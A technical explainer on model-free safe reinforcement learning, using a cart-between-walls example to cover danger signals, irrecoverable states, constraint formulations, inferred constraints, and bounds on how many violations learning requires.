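# Learning a safety constraint from experience: model-free safe reinforcement learning and its guarantees

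## Learning to avoid danger without a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers have used it to play games, control robots and drive vehicles. The learner's errors are harmless in a game, but they can break a physical robot or hurt a bystander. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that tries to prevent this harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines its goal as maximizing reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and in use.

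When control engineers have equations for how a system moves, they can compute in advance every state from which it can stay safe, and then keep it within that set. The most rigorous version of this, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, soon requires too much computation. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) report in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that engineers have applied the usual grid-based method to systems with at most six state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with their number. One of the model-free methods in the same survey handles 112 state variables. Model-free methods do not use the equations. They use a record of what happened after each action, including failures, to estimate which states and actions to avoid.

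### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines as follows. The state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of a self-driving car. The learner picks an action a, receives a numerical reward r, and arrives in a next state s′. A transition kernel gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point.

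Reward measures only the latest step. A value function U(s) is the average total reward that a policy will collect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less.

U(s) = average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets how far ahead rewards matter. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99. An action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected discounted total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

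An agent can estimate U from experience alone, because the value of a state equals, on average, the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Temporal-difference learning, which the book *Learning to Play* (2026) presents as perhaps the best-known method of this kind, moves the old estimate a little towards this sum after each observed transition.

U(s) ← U(s) + α[r + γU(s′) − U(s)]

Here α is a step size. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1 and the estimate for the next state is 6. The target is then 6.4 and the new estimate is 5.14. The method is model-free because the update uses a sample of the next state instead of the transition kernel. A model-based method first acquires a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then plans with it.

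Chen and colleagues note that model-free methods save memory and suit problems where a model is hard to build, but that many classical ones, including standard Q-learning, need more samples than the theoretical minimum in some regimes. This matters more when safety is at stake, because some of the extra samples may be accidents.

A method is model-free if the learner doesn't use the system's equations of motion, even if someone has them. The method in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) requires only observed transitions, which can come from experiments or from a simulator. A simulator contains equations of motion, but the learner receives only its output. Safety violations in a simulator hurt nobody, but what the learner concludes about safety applies to the simulator, not necessarily to the real system.

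### Two things a learner may lack

Learning safety "without a model" can mean that the learner is given no dynamics model, or that nobody tells it what counts as danger. Model-free methods handle only the lack of a dynamics model.

Suppose that a cart rolls from position 0.9 to position 1.1. The recorded transition holds two positions, two velocities and an acceleration, but nothing that marks 1.1 as harmful. A formula, a sensor or a person has to supply that label. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, learn without a dynamics model, but they rely on humans to define the unsafe states. The method from He and colleagues assumes no knowledge of the dynamics, but it is given a function whose sign shows whether a state breaks the constraint. In *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023), the practitioner specifies the unsafe states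 beforehand, and those states and the dynamics together uniquely determine which of the remaining states are safe. A model-free learner is therefore told which states are unsafe and has to learn from experience which of the others are safe.

### A cart between two walls

A cart on a straight track illustrates that missing half. The cart has position p and velocity v. The learner sets its acceleration a between −1 and 1 and must keep |p| ≤ 1. The danger signal is h = |p| − 1, which is positive outside the permitted stretch. Control engineers call this system the double integrator. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) test *FAITH*, a method that learns to correct unsafe actions, on this case because it has an exact solution.

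Let the cart move to the right, so that v is above 0. Under full braking, a = −1, its velocity after time t is v − t and its position is p + vt − t²/2. It stops at t = v, having covered v² − v²/2 = v²/2. No other choice stops it sooner: every permitted acceleration is at least −1, so at each moment until then the cart is at least as far to the right as a fully braking one. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on motion planning, derives the same stopping distance for a point mass. The cart can stay between the walls only if

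p + v²/2 ≤ 1 (for v above 0).

If the condition holds at a permitted position, the cart can stay within the permitted range forever by braking to a halt and then applying no force. For a cart moving left, the corresponding condition is p − v²/2 ≥ −1. Together with |p| ≤ 1, these inequalities define the safe set, the states from which some policy can avoid violations forever. The safety value V is the highest danger signal the cart will receive under the safest policy. It equals max(|p|, |q|) − 1, where q is the position at which full braking brings the cart to rest, and a state is safe when V is at most 0.

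| Position p | Velocity v | Danger signal h now | Stopping point q | Safety value V | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.82 | −0.18 | safe |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.12 | 0.12 | irrecoverable |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.48 | −0.20 | safe |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | safe, but only under full braking |

At p = 0.8 and v = 0.8, the cart is still 0.2 inside the limit, but it needs 0.32 to stop. Even under full braking, it passes the limit after about 0.31 time units, still moving at about 0.49. Such a state is irrecoverable, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no policy can avoid a later violation. Roboticists had this idea under other names before safe reinforcement learning adopted it. The paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced one of those names, and LaValle illustrates his "region of inevitable collision" with a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres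 from a wall.

Integrating the inequality above shows that irrecoverable states make up exactly a third of all states with |p| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 2. The share falls to a twelfth when speeds are limited to 1, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Zhang and colleagues drew 4,096 starting states at random from this smaller range and found that 350 were irrecoverable, close to the formula's prediction of about 341. The cart is unusually easy to analyse, since two lines of algebra identify its irrecoverable states. LaValle gives the contrasting example of a small aeroplane that has flown into a winding cave. Every state inside the cave may be irrecoverable, and so may many states outside from which the plane cannot avoid entering. For general systems, he saw no practical way to determine accurately whether a state is irrecoverable.

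### Why recognising danger is not enough

In the table, the cart at p = 0.8 has the same danger signal whether it moves right or left. A detector that reproduced h perfectly would classify both states as harmless. It would flag the cart moving right only after the cart had passed the limit, but braking is already too late at p = 0.8, so a learner has to predict violations before they happen to stay safe.

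Without a dynamics model, the learner has to make the prediction using the same kind of updates as in temporal-difference learning. Suppose the cart hits the right-hand limit many times during training. The state just before the impact gets a bad value, since the danger signal follows it directly. On later passes the state before that one gets a bad value too, and so on backwards along the track. The bad values don't spread to every state that ever preceded an accident, because V assumes the best available action. A cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 may have crashed often because the learner kept accelerating, but if braking from there leads to states with good values, the state is safe.

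The training data must therefore include braking. If the data contain only careless driving, the learner cannot distinguish an irrecoverable state from one that it merely handled badly. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on the same cart supports this. Their training data normally include trajectories driven by a backup policy whose only objective is safety. When they replaced those trajectories with ordinary ones, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to about 84%, with large differences between training runs. They suggest that the learned values had become unreliable for states and actions outside the data.

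How far ahead the learner must look depends on the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes a fixed number of steps within which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation, so a perfect planner looking that far ahead can avoid all such states. The cart satisfies this assumption. A cart that cannot stop within a distance d of the limit reaches it in less than √(2d) time units, and d is never more than 2, so the violation always occurs within 2 time units. Sue and colleagues prefer not to rely on such a bound, and some systems may not have a short one, such as a slowly leaking tank that nobody can refill.

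The learner cannot choose an action from state values alone. At p = 0.5 and v = 1 the safety value is 0, which is acceptable, but the learner cannot tell from that value that only full braking keeps it acceptable. To choose an action using V, it would have to predict the next state under each candidate action, which requires the dynamics model that it was meant to avoid. Many methods that learn their safety function from data have this problem in practice, as He and colleagues point out. A safety critic Q solves it by providing a learned estimate of future danger for a state and a candidate action together. The learner can then compare actions by their Q-values without computing where they lead.

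### Three families of method and three questions

Researchers have developed three main ways of turning these ideas into algorithms. Constrained policy optimization trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the average total cost of an episode under a limit. Methods based on learned reachability values estimate the worst danger signal still to come, as V does for the cart. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) proposed this approach because exact computation scales badly. Methods based on learned barrier functions look for a function that is at least 0 on a set of safe states and whose values from one state to the next satisfy a condition that keeps the system inside that set.

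Whichever family of methods an engineer chooses, the number of violations during training matters. Luo and Ma (2022) argue in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that a learner that receives a danger signal only after a violation can learn what is unsafe only from unsafe trajectories. Even on a simple pendulum, the methods of this kind that they tested needed at least 80. Their own algorithm had none, but it starts from a policy already known to be safe and learns a dynamics model, so it is not model-free.

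The learned safe set, the learner's estimate of the true one, may not be accurate beyond the training data. On the cart, Zhang and colleagues' method learned a boundary close to the exact one along the states that the cart visited, but a disturbance or a new task can push a system into states that it seldom or never visited in training.

Sue and colleagues prove that their filter, which replaces actions with low safety values, keeps the system in the safe set if the values are exact. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when the values are approximate. Even a small error can matter: on the cart, the true V at p = 0.8 and v = 0.8 is 0.12, so an estimate that is 0.12 too low would make an irrecoverable state look safe. We can measure such an error on the cart by comparing the estimate with the formula. Zhang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with 29 joints, for which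 they had no true safe set to compare with.

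## Specifying what counts as danger

Before training starts, the practitioner has to choose a danger signal h and decide how much danger is acceptable. A mistake in either choice affects everything the learner learns.

### Yes/no labels and graded signals

The simplest signal is a yes/no label, with h = 1 in an unsafe state and h = −1 everywhere else. A graded signal, such as the cart's h = |p| − 1, also measures how close a state is to being unsafe. It rises towards 0 as the cart nears a wall. Both signals mark the same states as unsafe, but the yes/no label stays at −1 until the learner's first violation, so it gives no warning that a wall is near.

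Suppose the cart starts in the middle of the track and brakes fully from three different speeds without ever reaching a wall.

| Starting speed | Stopping point | Highest graded signal | Highest yes/no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | −0.28 | −1 |
| 1.4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | −1 |

With the graded signal, the learner can estimate that danger begins just above a speed of 1.4 (the exact limit is √2, about 1.414). With yes/no labels, it gets three identical results, which it would also get on a track without walls, so it has to hit a wall to find out that there is one.

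A yes/no label is easier to provide than a graded signal, which needs a formula and a way to measure the quantities in it. The label can come from a bump sensor or an operator's stop button, and an operator can also provide it by blocking an action before it does any damage. The formula for a graded signal is easy to write for a wall but much harder for tailgating, which *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives as an example of a hard-to-specify danger. Yes/no labels also carry over between tasks. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used one such cost signal for six tasks, from a walking robot with a speed limit to simulated driving.

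After some violations, a learner can use yes/no labels to learn to grade how dangerous a state is. With γ = 0.99, a safety critic that adds up discounted future costs gives a state 0.90 for an unsafe step 10 steps ahead and 0.37 for one 100 steps ahead. This can fail when labels are rare. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, studied recorded highway driving in which an automatic supervisor ended each episode at the first unsafe step, when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. A critic trained on those labels predicted almost no danger elsewhere, even for states already very close to other cars.

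Their remedy spreads the cost of a stop over the steps before it. A network processes the episode step by step and predicts whether it will end in a stop. Each step's cost is the change in that prediction. If the prediction goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the first three steps cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The last costs 0.2 plus a correction of 0.1, which keeps the total at 1. Because totals do not change, the same policies satisfy a limit on total undiscounted cost. This does not hold with discounting, which gives more weight to the costs that the method moves earlier. Violation rates fell roughly fivefold on highway driving and a robot-arm task. The method still needs recorded violations to train on, and it identifies situations that tend to precede a stop, not necessarily the actions that caused it.

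Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) had a related problem with walking robots in *COP-Q*. A signal that is 1 while the robot is upright and 0 when it falls hardly ever changes, so their value estimates became too similar for the method to work reliably. They added forward speed to the safety signal, which made it vary more but also means that a faster robot counts as safer.

### How much danger to allow

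The second decision is which requirement the policy must meet. For an episode of T steps, let c_t be 1 if step t is unsafe, meaning h(s_t) > 0, and 0 otherwise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing such a requirement in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

The most popular safety constraint is the expected-cost constraint, which requires the average total cost of an episode to stay at or below a limit d.

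E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Safe RLHF, a method for making language models less harmful, uses a constraint of this kind. A chance constraint instead limits the probability that an episode contains any violation.

P(h(s_t) > 0 for at least one t) ≤ δ

A state-wise constraint allows no violation in any state that the system could visit.

h(s_t) ≤ 0 for every t, whatever happens

The almost-sure version requires this with probability one.

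P(h(s_t) ≤ 0 for every t) = 1

The last two differ only in events that are possible but have probability zero, such as a gust of wind of one exact strength, so no finite number of tests could distinguish them. The other differences are large. Suppose d is 25 unsafe steps, episodes last 1,000 steps, and each row below shows a pattern that a policy repeats every ten episodes.

| Unsafe steps in ten episodes | Average at most 25 | At most 10% of episodes with a violation | No episode above 25 | No violation |
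|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 in one, none in the other nine | met | met | broken | broken |
| 25 in each | met | broken | met | broken |
| 1 in one, none in the other nine | met | met | met | broken |
| None | met | met | met | met |

Twenty-five unsafe steps per episode may be tolerable if an unsafe step means driving slightly too fast, but only the last row is acceptable if it means hitting a pedestrian. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend limits on totals for quantities such as energy use, and limits at every step for avoiding accidents. However, their formula for the per-step limit constrains the average cost at each step, which is weaker than a state-wise constraint. An allowance of 0.01 per step permits an average of ten unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

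An expected-cost constraint can also limit the probability of a violation, because that probability is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. If episodes average at most 0.1 unsafe steps, at most 10% of them contain a violation, but an average of 25 gives no useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1. This bound doesn't hold for discounted costs. At γ = 0.99, a single unsafe step at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the discounted total, so a policy that crashed at that step in every episode would still meet a limit of 0.01.

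Setting a very low limit can make an agent less safe. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compared limits of 2 and 25 per episode for PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts a penalty to enforce a cost limit, and the stricter limit gave worse results for both reward and safety. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain that limits near zero are difficult because they are easy to break over thousands of steps, and one cannot tell from the total which action was at fault. A limit of 25 may therefore reflect what an algorithm can achieve more than how much harm is acceptable.

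### Signals learned from people and data

Some dangers, such as a wobbling tower of blocks, are easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. For these, a practitioner can train a failure classifier, a network that learns from labelled images to predict whether a state is a failure, and use its output as h. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, did this for a robot arm playing Jenga. They recorded 720 attempts, 90 of which were failures.

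Inverse constraint learning identifies unsafe states without needing labels for them. It starts from demonstrations by an expert who does a task well and safely, and the reward the expert was pursuing. The algorithm trains a policy to collect that reward without any constraint, then trains a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. If the policy drives through a forest and the expert drives around it, the classifier marks the forest as forbidden. The algorithm then trains a new policy that avoids the forbidden states, compares it with the expert again, and repeats.

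Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that an ideal algorithm for inferring a constraint from a safe expert's demonstrations recovers both the unsafe states and the states from which reaching them is inevitable. A safe expert never enters either, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish them. The researchers tested this with about 200 demonstrations for each of two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, that had to avoid the same round obstacle. For both cars, the inferred constraint resembled the exact set of states from which a collision was inevitable, and that set was larger for the sluggish car.

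An inferred constraint therefore depends on the machine the expert drove. An expert driving the cart would never enter the irrecoverable state p = 0.8, v = 0.8. A cart with brakes twice as strong could safely pass through that state, stopping at p = 0.96, but the inferred constraint would still forbid it.

The proof also assumes that the expert sometimes visits every safe state. Without this, an algorithm can mistake safe states for forbidden ones, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) shows. The experiment used 20 demonstrations on a six-by-six grid, where some experts preferred grass and others rocks, and all had to avoid water. The paper's algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several harmless cells that no expert had visited.

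Yang and Sibai measured how much safety is lost when a learner has to infer the labels. They simulated an inverted pendulum, a point robot, a car and a quadrotor, and generated expert runs using a safety rule hidden from the learner (150 runs for the robot, 100 for the car and 60 for the quadrotor). They inferred a constraint from these runs, used it to label new simulated states, and trained a barrier function on those labels as a safety filter. For comparison, they trained another barrier function on the same kind of data with the true labels. The table gives percentages of test runs, and a collision means any entry into an unsafe state.

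| System | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

Inferred labels worked about as well as true ones for the pendulum, but led to many more collisions for the quadrotor, which has the most state variables. Part of that gap comes from a shortcut used to save training time. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor collided in 9.3% of runs, still about six times as often as with true labels. The method also needs the equations of motion and a controller that can already do the task, so it is not model-free.

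Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn a dynamics model from the demonstrations instead of using the equations. They use the model to test small changes to the expert's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, a perfect expert would have made it unless a constraint forbade it, so the algorithm treats the resulting states as probably unsafe. On five simulated robots, this reduced the number of unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode by 34.6% to 96.8% (from 87.5 to 2.8 in the best case) compared with an earlier method that also had access to data from possibly unsafe policies. The approach depends on a near-perfect expert and a known reward. If the expert merely overlooked a better route, the algorithm would mistake that route for a dangerous one.

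### Dangers that the signal never marks

Suppose the cart carries an open tank that spills when the cart brakes hard. Neither the signal h = |p| − 1 nor the recorded positions and velocities measure spills. The learner would get the same data if the tank were sealed, so it would learn the same policy in both cases. More data of this kind or a different algorithm would not help. The learned safety values could even cause spills, because at p = 0.5 and v = 1, for example, a perfect safety filter would require full braking.

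The learner's own statistics would not reveal the omission, because they would show zero violations. The evidence would be damage in an episode where h never rose above 0, such as a puddle under the track after an apparently perfect run. Detecting the omission requires a record of harm that does not depend on h, such as inspections, incident reports or an operator's emergency stops. If harm occurs while a correctly measured h stays at or below 0, someone has to change the signal, because a more accurate critic would reproduce the same mistake.

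Inverse constraint learning can also miss dangers, because it detects a danger only if ignoring it would have earned more reward. If the expert's deliveries never made it worthwhile to go near a staircase, the unconstrained policy would not go there either, and comparing it with the expert would provide no evidence about stairs. The missing constraint might become apparent only when a new delivery address made the stairs the shortest route.

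One reply is that a learner can be pessimistic about anything unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict what happens next and treat their disagreement u as a sign that the robot is leaving familiar territory. With this report's sign convention, their extended danger signal is

max(h, κ(u − ε)),

where ε is the highest disagreement that still counts as familiar and κ is a scaling factor. A state now counts as unsafe if the classifier recognises a failure or if the networks disagree too much. In one simulation, a car had to stay out of a region that none of its 1,000 training runs had entered, and no failure label existed. The method still classified states with a balanced accuracy of 94%, which is the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states. This was a favourable case, since the unfamiliar region and the unsafe region were the same.

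A harder test required a simulated robot arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41% of episodes without a filter, in 30% with a filter that used only the labelled failures, and in 20% when the filter was also pessimistic. With a pessimistic filter that had no failure labels, it failed in 28%, so pessimism did not replace the labels. Pessimism also raised the share of actions the filter overrode from 7% to about 38%, and the share of unfinished episodes from 1% to 8%.

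Pessimism helps with dangers that are missing from the training data, but not with those that are in the data but labeled "safe". The cart with the open tank may have braked hard thousands of times in training, so the data cover hard braking well, but every example is labeled "safe".

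## How many violations learning requires

If the danger signal is a yes/no label, a learner cannot find out which actions are safe without risking a violation, even when the signal is correct. Before the learner tries an action, its record is the same whether the action is harmless or harmful, so if it would try the action when it is harmless, it would also try it when it is harmful. It can rule out harm only by never trying the action, but then it never learns whether the action was safe.

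In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that unsafe events are unavoidable in model-free training and work out how to limit them. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) state more generally that an agent that starts with no information about a system cannot ensure zero violations with high probability.

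Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove a version for systems that move continuously and whose drift, the way they move without control, is unknown. Even if the effects of the controller's actions are known exactly, a single observation of the state is not enough to guarantee safety at the edge of the safe set, because for any action there is some drift that would carry the system out. A brief record of recent motion is enough, but only if the rough strength and direction of each control's effect are known and the controls can push every state variable directly. The cart fails the second condition, because a force changes its velocity immediately but its position only later.

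Learning a safety constraint requires violating it unless the learner has information from outside the trials. That information can be a policy that engineers already trust, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), or a description of the danger in ordinary language. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) assumes that such a description is available when the recorded data contain no unsafe states.

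### Separate actions

Castellano and colleagues begin with actions that do not affect one another, like a row of slot machines. Action a does damage with an unknown probability μ_a each time the learner takes it. The action is unsafe if μ_a is above 0, and each trial that does damage is a violation. The learner discards an action the first time it does damage and keeps choosing among the rest.

This rule never discards a safe action, and with enough training it causes exactly one violation for each unsafe action. No other rule could identify all the unsafe actions with certainty from fewer violations, because an action that has not yet caused a violation might still be safe.

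The number of violations leaves out the unsafe trials that happened to end well. Castellano and colleagues therefore also count exposure, the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. An action with damage probability μ takes 1/μ trials on average to do damage for the first time, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. With M unsafe actions, this gives a limit that holds however long training lasts:

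expected exposure ≤ 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μ_M

Suppose there are three unsafe actions, with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001.

| Damage probability | Violations before discarding | Expected unsafe trials | Chance of no damage in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Total | 3 | 1,012 | |

The unsafe action least likely to cause a violation on any one trial accounts for 1,000 of the 1,012 trials of unsafe actions, though it causes no more violations than either of the others. It also determines how long training must last. If the learner picks evenly among the three unsafe actions and seven safe ones, it tries each safe action about as often as this one, so it needs about 8,000 trials to find all three unsafe actions. An engineer who stops after 100 trials of each action will most likely leave this one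 in the learned safe set.

Nor can the engineer tell from the formula when to stop, since it contains the unknown probabilities. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, an earlier paper that used the name "handicap" for exposure, pointed out this drawback. Their remedy is to set a tolerance, such as a damage probability of 10%, and to discard an action only when its record gives strong enough evidence that it exceeds the tolerance. The later paper bounds the expected number of trials of each unsafe action by

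1 + log(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε).

Here μ is the tolerance, and an action counts as clearly acceptable if its damage probability is at most μ − ε. The number α is the highest permitted chance of discarding a clearly acceptable action, and kl measures how easily data can distinguish the two probabilities. The engineer now chooses every quantity in the formula.

With a tolerance of 10%, a clearly acceptable level of 5% and α = 0.05, the bound is 146 trials. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1% and the acceptable level to 0.05% raises the bound to about 15,500. At either bound, an action just above the tolerance would do damage about 15 times before the learner discarded it, compared with once under the strict rule, because a single accident proves that an action is not perfectly safe but does not show that its accident rate is too high.

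Still, both bounds are finite, because a learner looking for unsafe actions can drop each one for good once it finds it. The search for the most rewarding action is usually measured by regret, the total reward lost compared with the best choice. Regret grows without limit, although only logarithmically, because the learner has to keep checking the alternatives.

### Actions with delayed consequences

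On the cart, damage can come well after the action that made it inevitable. A learner that discarded only the last action before each collision would blame the brakes. Castellano and colleagues deal with this by learning a barrier function B(s, a) for each pair of a state and an action. It is 0 as long as the pair may be safe and −∞ once the learner knows that it is unsafe. All pairs start at 0. After a transition from s to s′, with c = 1 if it did damage and c = 0 if not, the update is

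B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − c) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

The middle term is log 0 = −∞ if the action does damage and log 1 = 0 otherwise. The last term is −∞ only if every action in the next state is already at −∞. The learner therefore permanently marks a state-action pair as unsafe when the action does damage or leads to a state with no acceptable action left.

Suppose the cart can brake, coast or accelerate, and each action lasts 0.5 time units. From the irrecoverable state p = 0.8, v = 0.8, all three actions take the cart past the limit. After one violation with each action, the learner has marked the whole state. Coasting from p = 0.4 at the same speed leads to that state, so the learner can mark this choice as soon as the cart arrives there. Braking from p = 0.4 would stop the cart at p = 0.72, so that action keeps its value of 0.

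To count the samples this takes, Castellano and colleagues analyse a learner that repeatedly picks an unmarked pair at random and observes one transition from it. The expected number of samples until it has marked every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · |S||A| / ρ · log(|S||A| + 1).

|S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so |S||A| is the number of pairs. The smallest probability of any transition that can happen at all is ρ, and the proof applies the same minimum to damage. L is the lag, the largest number of steps that one may have to wait after an unsafe action before its damage can appear. The logarithm allows for the last few unsafe pairs, which take longest to find because the learner mostly draws other pairs.

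For 100 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 5, the bound is 6 × 4,000 × 5.99, or about 144,000 samples. Rare events again make learning slow. With ρ = 0.001, the bound would be 14.4 million samples. The bound also applies to the expected exposure, because unsafe samples are a subset of all samples. But each of the 400 state-action pairs can do damage only once before the learner marks it, so at most 400 samples are damaging.

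Castellano and colleagues call their bound loose, but it is still far below the usual bounds for learning a nearly optimal policy. The usual bounds contain the factor 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), where ε is the permitted loss of reward. This factor is 100 million at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The barrier learner avoids it because it only has to detect whether damage is possible, not estimate how much reward each choice will bring.

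All of this assumes that the learner can sample any state-action pair at will. In the proof, it can observe that coasting from p = 0.4 leads to the irrecoverable state, then move on to an unrelated pair. A real cart in that state goes on to hit the wall, and the limit of 400 does not count that collision. Choosing the starting state freely usually requires a simulator, and *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) notes that for complex environments a perfect simulator is often as hard to build as a model.

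Castellano and colleagues' own experiment was closer to ordinary training. A simulated robot moved at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle in the middle. They divided its positions and headings into 3,528 states with 8 actions each, or 28,224 state-action pairs. Every episode started from a random state and ended at a collision or after 100 steps, and the learner trained its barrier for two million episodes. A second learner then used this barrier while it learned to drive to a goal. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs at every stage the paper reports, while ordinary Q-learning succeeded in only 49 of 100 after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. The comparison doesn't count the two million episodes used to train the barrier or the collisions in them.

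The strict definition of safety also limits where the method applies. A state-action pair is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to damage. If a rare gust could push the cart past the limit from anywhere on the track, every pair is unsafe, and with enough samples the learner will mark them all as unsafe. Castellano and colleagues also describe a version that allows a fixed number of damaging events per run and adds the remaining allowance to the state. This version doesn't solve the problem, because gusts may use up any fixed allowance over an endless run.

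### Limits on average cost

Most of the theory on violations during training concerns the expected-cost constraint. The learner uses one policy per episode, and the episode counts as a violation if that policy's average total cost is above the limit d. The size of the violation is the excess over d. A learner with "zero violation" may therefore still enter unsafe states in every episode.

These theorems do not cover a limit of zero either. They assume that some policy is strictly safe, meaning that its average cost is below the limit by some positive amount, called the slack. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy is strictly safe when the limit d is zero.

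Within this framework, the number of violations learning requires depends on what the learner knows at the start. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that a learner that knows a strictly safe policy can keep every episode within the limit, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, estimates transition probabilities, rewards and costs by counting. It adds an uncertainty margin to every estimated cost, which makes it pessimistic about safety, and another to every estimated reward, which makes it favor unfamiliar actions. At first it uses only the known policy. Once its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between the policy's true cost and the limit, it may choose any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. As the data grow, the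 margins shrink and more policies qualify.

If the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit it stays, it has no safe policy to start from. For this case, Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, which aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks over time. Its total violation stays below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. Earlier algorithms guaranteed only that the total would grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes.

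With 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a slack of 1, this constant bound is equivalent to about 40 billion episodes at the maximum cost, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. An episode can exceed the limit by at most its own length, so the theorem gives no guarantee about the first 40 billion episodes. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the proof does not show that.

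#### Whether safe episodes can make up for unsafe ones

A total can also hide violations if episodes below the limit cancel out those above it. Suppose the limit is 25 and the learner's policies alternate between average costs of 0 and 50. The total violation over 1,000 episodes is then zero, but it is 12,500 if only the excesses are counted. A safe episode does not undo the harm done in an unsafe one. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that bounds that allow cancellation do not make the learning process safe.

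The best-known model-free guarantee is zero total violation, which Wei and colleagues proved for Triple-Q. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) had earlier bounded total violation by the number of steps raised to a power above 0.75. Triple-Q learns one Q-function for reward and another for the constraint, and gives the second more weight when recent episodes have fallen short of the constraint. However, safe episodes cancel unsafe ones in the total, and the proof holds only for very long training. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 1, it requires more than 10⁵⁰ episodes. The proof also covers only learners that keep a separate table entry for each state and action, not the neural-network version that Wei and colleagues tested.

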